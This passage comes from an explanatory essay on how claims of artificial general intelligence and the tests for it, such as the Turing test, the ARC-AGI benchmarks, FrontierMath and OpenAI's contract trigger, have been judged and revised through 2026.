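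The *Nature* comment first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and later dismisses the requirement to do physical tasks as anthropocentric. Daniel Story replied that the definition was anthropocentric to begin with. Leaving out physical tasks is reasonable, but the definition should exclude them from the start.

Company leaders have been vaguer. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the moment general AI arrived, saying "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", though on an earnings call quoted in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* he called such milestones "kind of senseless at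 this point". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test.

OpenAI once had a practical reason to define AGI, because parts of its agreement with Microsoft depended on reaching it. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced this trigger with a fixed period. When asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the word was no longer tied to the agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept. A company can call a model AGI much more freely when the label has no contractual consequences.

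Gary Marcus, by contrast, answered Huang with a test he had already published. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten very different tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence that an AI was general. This is a fair way to disagree, but researchers have proposed so many tests, including making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and earning a university degree, that an optimist can nearly always find one that a machine has passed and a sceptic can find one that it hasn't. Writing a test down in advance therefore guards against bias only if people also choose in advance which test to use.

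### What happened to each criterion

| Test | Result by December 2026 | Treatment of the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, five minutes | Passed in 2025 | Kept by the testers; its main critics had rejected it beforehand |
| Loebner's larger prizes | Nobody won them | Kept |
| Kurzweil and Kapor's bet | Open until 2029 | Kept, even when Kurzweil could have claimed a win |
| Metaculus's weakly general AI | Three of four parts met, by Mollick's count | Kept, though Mollick counted several models as one |
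| ARC-AGI-1 | Breakthrough in December 2024 | Replaced afterwards, though work on the successor had probably begun |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | Replaced, with the successor under way before models did well |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% with an adapted setup | Kept as a pass mark; successor planned for a reason given beforehand |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Kept; work on harder tests began before the pass |
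| AGI trigger in OpenAI's agreement | Never applied | Replaced by a fixed period |

None of these is a clear case of someone promising to accept a test and then disowning it because a machine passed. That is encouraging, but people who publish a pass mark know that others will hold them to it. If someone privately thought that a machine able to chat like a person must be intelligent, then changed their mind after using a chatbot, there is no record to check.

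Turing's other prediction has failed so far. Machines can pass his test, and people who describe them as thinking still expect to be contradicted.

People can also stop being impressed without contradicting anybody. In a blog post of 25 November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed a paper that Yupan Liu had written with the help of AI. The paper settles how much a quantum computer can verify by exchanging two messages with an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover. Aaronson wrote that it would have been one of the top results of 2025, but within days of its appearance he had almost forgotten it because so many other results had come out. He had got used to such results much faster than anyone got used to computer chess, but he didn't say that the problem was easy or that solving it took no intelligence.
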